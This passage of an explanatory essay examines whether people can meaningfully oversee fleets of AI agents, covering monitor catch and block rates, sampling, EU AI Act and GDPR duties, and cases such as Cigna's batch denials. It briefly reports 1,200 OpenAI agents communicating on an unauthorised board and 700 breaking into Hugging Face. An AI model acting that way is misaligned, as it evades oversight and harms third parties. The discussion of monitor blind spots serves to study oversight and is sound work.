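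The study also provides rare data on whether people and programs miss the same commands. Testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15 per cent), but only six of the 116 that it allowed (5 per cent). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A few especially deceptive commands could have produced this pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that a person will catch what the program misses.

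Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

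### What a block rate leaves out

Anthropic screens its own agents on a far larger scale. Soni reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. At five seconds per decision, people would have needed about 1.4 million hours to make a billion decisions, which is a month's full-time work for some 8,700 people.

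The block rate of one in 47,000 shows how often the monitor intervened, but not how many dangerous actions it missed. Assuming all 21,000 blocks were justified, about 4,400 dangerous actions got through that month if the monitor catches 83 per cent of them, about 21,000 if it catches half, and about 190,000 if it catches a tenth.

Auto mode's published error rates can't fill this gap. If the monitor had blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, it would have stopped about four million in August, nearly 200 times as many as it did. The two sets of figures must describe different checks, settings or mixes of actions.

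A second system analyses what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At an hour each, 50 cases would take one person little more than a working week. But because people see only the cases that the automated checks ranked highest, they can spot false alarms but learn very little about what the checks missed.

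### Inspecting a sample

To find out what automated checks miss, a person can inspect a random sample of the work they passed. If a share *p* of the work is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* results contains at least one fault is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 5 per cent faulty work, a sample of 20 contains a fault about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

| Share of work that is faulty | Chance that a sample of 20 contains a fault | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
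|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The person also has to recognise the fault. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of faults would find one in the sample of 20 only 56 per cent of the time, so a clean sample gives little reassurance. Even a perfect reviewer who found nothing wrong in 20 results could say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 14 per cent of the work was faulty.

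Sampling measures quality but prevents few faults by itself. Inspecting a random 20 of the week's 200 changes at six minutes each takes two hours instead of 20, but on average it catches at most one of the ten faulty changes. A supervisor who picks suspicious changes will probably find more faults in those two hours, but can't use the results to estimate what share of the rest are faulty. It therefore makes sense to read every risky change and a random few of the others.

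Random samples are almost useless for finding very rare dangers. If 4,400 dangerous actions had got past Anthropic's monitor among a billion decisions, a sample of 1,000 allowed actions would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, measures such misses much more efficiently, but it tests only for dangers that somebody has already imagined.

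### The dispute over large fleets

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that people can't supervise large fleets even with layers like these. He wrote in September 2026 that people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents, and that no person or group could follow everything a larger number was doing. He would outlaw large swarms. His number is a judgement, not a measurement, but others who run agents set themselves lower limits. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, told Clark (2026), in *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*, that he had learnt to run no more than two or three.

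Davenport's main example is a test in which 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately. The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This is hard to screen for because each message might look harmless when a program checks it alone. According to Mint, Anthropic says its monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, but that is a design goal, not a measured catch rate.

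Supporters of layered checks can argue that nobody needs to follow every agent. Waymo's remote assistants don't watch 43 cars each, and the people at Anthropic who examine 50 cases a week don't watch 30,000 agents. But Mitchell and colleagues caution that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) sets a more demanding test, requiring overseers to know what a system can do, see enough of what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. Anthropic's first monitor can intervene in time, but only against dangers it recognises. The people who receive the 50 cases can investigate them only after the agents have acted.

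Supporters of large fleets can also point to how well agents now organise themselves. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* says its author had expected people to design how groups of agents work together, much as they design companies, but now thinks AI can learn to do it. That removes some of the planning that keeps fleets small, but it doesn't show that agents can check the work they divide up. One of the author's agents did notice a wrong project number in an email the author had sent. This example shows that agents can catch mistakes, but not how many they miss. Davenport notes that Google DeepMind researchers also want agents to monitor one another, but describe how to do so as an unsolved problem.

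A limit based only on the number of agents would be crude. A limit of ten, for example, would forbid 50 agents from converting separate files that tests can compare with the originals, but would permit nine agents with full access to live customer data. For the file conversion, a supervisor can measure how often the checks miss errors and can undo mistakes, so layered checks could reasonably support far more than ten agents.

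Davenport's case is stronger when a single missed action could do lasting damage, because the number of misses grows with the fleet even if the checks stay just as good. If each agent attempts something seriously harmful once in 1,000 days and a monitor stops 83 per cent of attempts, one attempt gets through about every 590 days with ten agents, and about five get through every day with 30,000.

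## Does a legal duty of human oversight still mean anything when one person covers many agents?

A legal duty of human oversight can still constrain how organisations use agents, but the main European one, in the EU's AI Act, doesn't limit how many agents one person may cover. It applies only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. For those uses, people must be able to understand, override and stop the AI system, and organisations must put capable people in charge of it. Ordinary programming isn't classed as high-risk, so the duty probably wouldn't cover most of the fleets described so far, including Amelia's.

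Hiring is a high-risk use. Suppose a recruiter supervises ten agents that each screen 60 job applications a day. In a seven-hour day, the recruiter could spend at most 42 seconds on each of the 600 applications. Whether that is lawful depends on what the law requires the recruiter to do.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires a provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

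The system must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the recruiter's screen might satisfy this requirement without changing how often the recruiter accepts a bad ranking.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so covering many agents is not in itself a breach. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people can play in running AI systems, defines an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise treats the duty as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. The recruiter may therefore let the agents handle routine applications, as long as real intervention remains possible.

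But effective intervention is hard to guarantee with agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. A stop button prevents the next rejection email but doesn't recall the ones already sent. The recruiter also has to notice a problem before pressing the button, and problems are harder to notice with ten agents to watch.

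The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, in this case the recruiter's employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The employer must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Otherwise, it may organise its own resources as it chooses.

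Neither article limits the number of systems, agents or decisions per overseer. The closest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, although police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the law considers this disproportionate. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person can check, so the same two people could check five a day or 500.

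The Act's general wording could still limit how many agents one person may oversee. If tests showed that the recruiter could detect anomalies with three agents but not with ten, the employer would struggle to argue that oversight of ten was effective or that the recruiter had the necessary support. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene", in the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. With many agents, those mechanisms would have to show which agent needs attention and provide a way to stop it.

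### When the duties begin

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late.

| High-risk system | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | 2 December 2027 |
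| AI in products covered by specified EU product laws, such as a safety component | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on those dates remain outside the rules unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that buys a hiring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could avoid Articles 14 and 26 for years. Public authorities and their providers, however, must make existing systems comply by 2 August 2030.

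Until then, liability for defective products may put some pressure on providers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new liability rules. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that these rules let courts order disclosure and sometimes presume that a product was defective or caused the harm. But the rules concern compensation and don't require anyone to staff oversight properly.

The European Commission's guidance doesn't give a limit either. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, cover which systems count as high-risk, not how to oversee them. A separate programme, described in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, included guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Those guidelines would be a natural place to address workload.

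Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the draft, adding a person doesn't remove a system from the high-risk class, because the person doesn't change what the system is for. Agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose also count together as one system. That stops a company from splitting a hiring system into parts that look harmless. But it also means that a limit on *systems* per person wouldn't cap the number of agents one person oversees, since the recruiter's system could contain ten agents or 100.

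### When a human decision counts as human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies and requires more of the person making an individual decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on contract or consent, the person affected can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

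Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve". Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply an automatic profile without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

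The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the score could determine the outcome without either company having to answer for it under Article 22.

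The court didn't define "strongly" by how many seconds a reviewer spends or what share of scores they overrule. But its reasoning puts the recruiter at risk, because if an agent's low score almost always leads to rejection, the recruiter's name on the email may make little difference. In forty-two seconds, the recruiter might notice that an applicant lacks a required licence, but could hardly weigh the whole application against the agent's reasoning.

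The two EU laws therefore call for different kinds of human involvement. A decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if a person takes a real part in making it, but under Article 14 of the AI Act, a person can oversee thousands of decisions without taking part in most of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that well-prepared oversight of the Article 14 kind may protect people better than inserting a person into every decision. That is plausible when the person has 42 seconds for each. But an employer can't satisfy the GDPR just by showing that its AI Act oversight is good, because rejected applicants may still have rights under Article 22.

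### Signing off 300,000 denials

California has a stricter rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The law sets no maximum number of cases per doctor, but a doctor would struggle to consider a clinical history in a few seconds.

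The best-known case of mass sign-off came before that law. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared diagnoses with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for them, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying the process simply sorted common, low-cost claims after treatment and didn't deny anyone care.

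At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. That is an average, so some reviews may have been careful, but even if the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4 per cent. Giving every claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of nearly 80 full-time doctors over the two months.

Patients sued Cigna, alleging that it unlawfully used an automated tool to deny their claims, and the case was still going more than three years after the report. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) says that on 30 October 2026 the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of three million people.

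Qualified doctors did sign the denials in the Cigna case, so a rule that only required a doctor's approval would have changed nothing. California's newer wording is stricter because it specifies what the doctor must consider. A record of 1.2 seconds per claim would be strong evidence that the doctor hadn't considered it.

### Officials who could overrule but seldom did

Poland's job centres had a similar problem with their unemployment profiling system, introduced in 2014. It sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

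Clerks had formal authority to overrule the system but did so in less than 1 per cent of cases. Their reasons included a lack of time and fear of repercussions from their supervisors, though the low rate could also mean that the sorting was nearly always right.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a harsher example from India, where some people were denied food at ration shops that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Under the paper's two conditions for meaningful control, the system must respond to people's reasons, and someone must be able to trace its behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. The ration shops met neither condition, because the system didn't respond to the constitutional commitment to food and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusals. The case didn't involve an official signing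 off decisions in bulk, but it shows why counting the people present is a poor way to judge oversight.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that laws like these often make matters worse. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. All relied on people being able to oversee algorithms well, but he found that the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, so they follow some bad advice and overrule some that is good.

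Second, he argues that even when oversight fails, the policies let a government adopt an algorithm it would otherwise have had to reject as unreliable or unfair, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. Wisconsin's Supreme Court reasoned somewhat like this in 2016, when it let judges consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing partly because they remained free to disregard it. The safeguard makes the system look acceptable without fixing it. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the result.

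*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling how much AI output reaches reviewers, cites Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame without having had meaningful control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses a similar term, Fink's "liability sponge", in its discussion of Article 14. The recruiter could easily become such a person. If the agents wrongly reject 12 of the day's 600 applicants, the log will show that the recruiter approved all 12 rejections, but it may not show that the employer allowed 42 seconds for each applicant.

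Green would replace this approach with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the case. Under such a rule, an agency that wants one official to cover ten agents would bear the burden of proof before the agents start work.

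### Can oversight be made to work?

One reply to Green is that people fail at oversight largely because organisations give them too little time, information and power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It recommends that reviewers form their own view before seeing the system's recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and have a workload that leaves time to think. Auditors would re-examine a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system to look for rubber-stamping.

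Requiring clerks to give reasons when they agree with the system would address part of the problem in Poland. If they have to write an explanation only when they overrule it, agreeing is easier on a busy day. Requiring an explanation either way removes that advantage, although clerks can paste the same sentence into every case.

Organisations can also do some of the oversight before the agents start. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight should include setting agents' limits in advance, and that this fits Article 14. For the recruiter, that could mean forbidding agents to reject anyone for an employment gap and requiring them to refer unusual qualifications to a person. The remaining decisions then need less vigilance. But the rules catch only problems that someone foresaw, and the proposal leaves open how providers and deployers should divide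 responsibility.

Oversight slows work down, which creates pressure to cut it. To ease that pressure, *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests that software hold only the action that needs approval and whatever depends on it, and let the rest of the work continue. An agent waiting for permission to reject one applicant could keep reading other applications, so the recruiter would feel less pressure to approve quickly just to restart it. The recruiter would still have the same number of approvals to make, though, and if the queue grew all day, the employer would still need more reviewers or fewer applications.

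*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes limiting the material sent for review to what reviewers can handle. If a proper review takes six minutes, the recruiter can manage 70 applications a day. The employer could hire eight more recruiters to cover 600, start fewer agents, or find a way to decide some applications fairly without a full review. Air traffic managers already limit traffic when a sector is too full, but the AI Act leaves this choice to the deployer.

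The other reply to Green is that oversight does more than catch errors. It also lets people affected by a decision argue their case to a person who can consider new facts and change the result. This contestability can work even when nobody could have spotted the mistake in advance. A rejected applicant, for example, may know that the agent misread a foreign degree, which a supervisor could not have discovered from the agent's summary.

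Letting people contest decisions also scales differently, because the recruiter reconsiders only the cases in which someone objects. If the agents reject 540 applicants a day and 5 per cent of them object, the recruiter has 27 cases to reconsider and could spend about 15 minutes on each. That is a far better use of seven hours than approving 600 decisions at 42 seconds each. But it helps only people who know they can object and have the time and confidence to do so. If the agents systematically misjudge people who rarely complain, the low number of appeals will be falsely reassuring.

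Neither reply fully answers Green's objection. Most people who propose remedies accept his evidence that an ordinary person in an ordinary approval queue does badly. They disagree with him mainly about whether better conditions would help enough. An organisation can test this with its own reviewers, and Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable even for someone more optimistic than he is.

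### How to tell real oversight from a signature

Regulators could test oversight by inspecting documents or by measuring what overseers do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which cost more and depend on the setting. Each of these measures reveals something, and an organisation can satisfy each of them without overseeing much:

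| Test | What it can reveal | How to pass it on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Whether a person could have read the case | Leave cases open on the screen |
| Authority | Whether the reviewer may change the result | Grant the power but punish its use |
| Competence | Whether the reviewer could recognise a mistake | Collect certificates and job titles |
| Override rate | Whether the reviewer ever disagrees | Overrule a quota of trivial cases |
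| Catch rate on planted errors | Whether the reviewer finds known mistakes | Plant obvious errors or warn reviewers |
| Workload cap | Whether there is time for each case | Count a batch as one decision |

Review time works best as a lower limit. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator who finds that average can conclude that the reviews were inadequate without assessing the doctors' skill. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a review was careful.

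Authority and competence are the tests closest to the wording of Article 26, and they are easy to document. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. It would be better to examine what happened the last few times a reviewer overruled the system. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability for AI applications, distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from review that questions the evidence. It warns that an oversight procedure can't guarantee that an institution will be willing to accept the consequences of an override. For the recruiter, one consequence might be a missed hiring target.

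Mitchell and colleagues suggest addressing this through job design. The overseer shouldn't benefit from the output being approved, and the employer should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly fails the first condition, whatever training they have had. A small company may struggle to find anyone who meets it.

Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If 2 per cent of the agents' decisions are wrong, a perfect recruiter would overrule 12 a day, but a careless recruiter could reach the same number by overruling 12 at random, most of them correct. A regulator would have to look at which decisions the recruiter changed.

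Planted errors come closest to measuring whether a reviewer can find mistakes, but a reviewer who catches an error may not be able to correct it. Suppose an employer adds 50 fictional applicants whom the agents wrongly reject. The recruiter flags 40 of them (80 per cent), but a manager refuses to reopen 25 of those cases because the vacancies have closed, so only 15 of the 50 (30 per cent) end with the right result. A test of legal oversight should follow each planted case to the final decision, because Article 14 covers the power to reverse an outcome as well as the ability to notice a problem.

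A workload cap is the only one of these tests that directly limits how thinly an organisation spreads its overseers, and it is the easiest to define badly. Ten agents that each handle six applications a day make less work than one that handles 600, so a cap on agents could permit the heavier load. A cap on decisions is better, provided that approving 50 cases with one click counts as 50 decisions. The right number would vary with the work, as it does for remote assistants of driverless cars, and Senator Markey's planned standards for them also left out a fixed ratio. A regulator could instead require each deployer to set its own cap, justify it with catch rates measured at that workload, and repeat the measurement before giving anyone more agents. An employer that tested its recruiter with three agents on a quiet morning couldn't use the result to justify assigning the recruiter ten agents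 for a full day.
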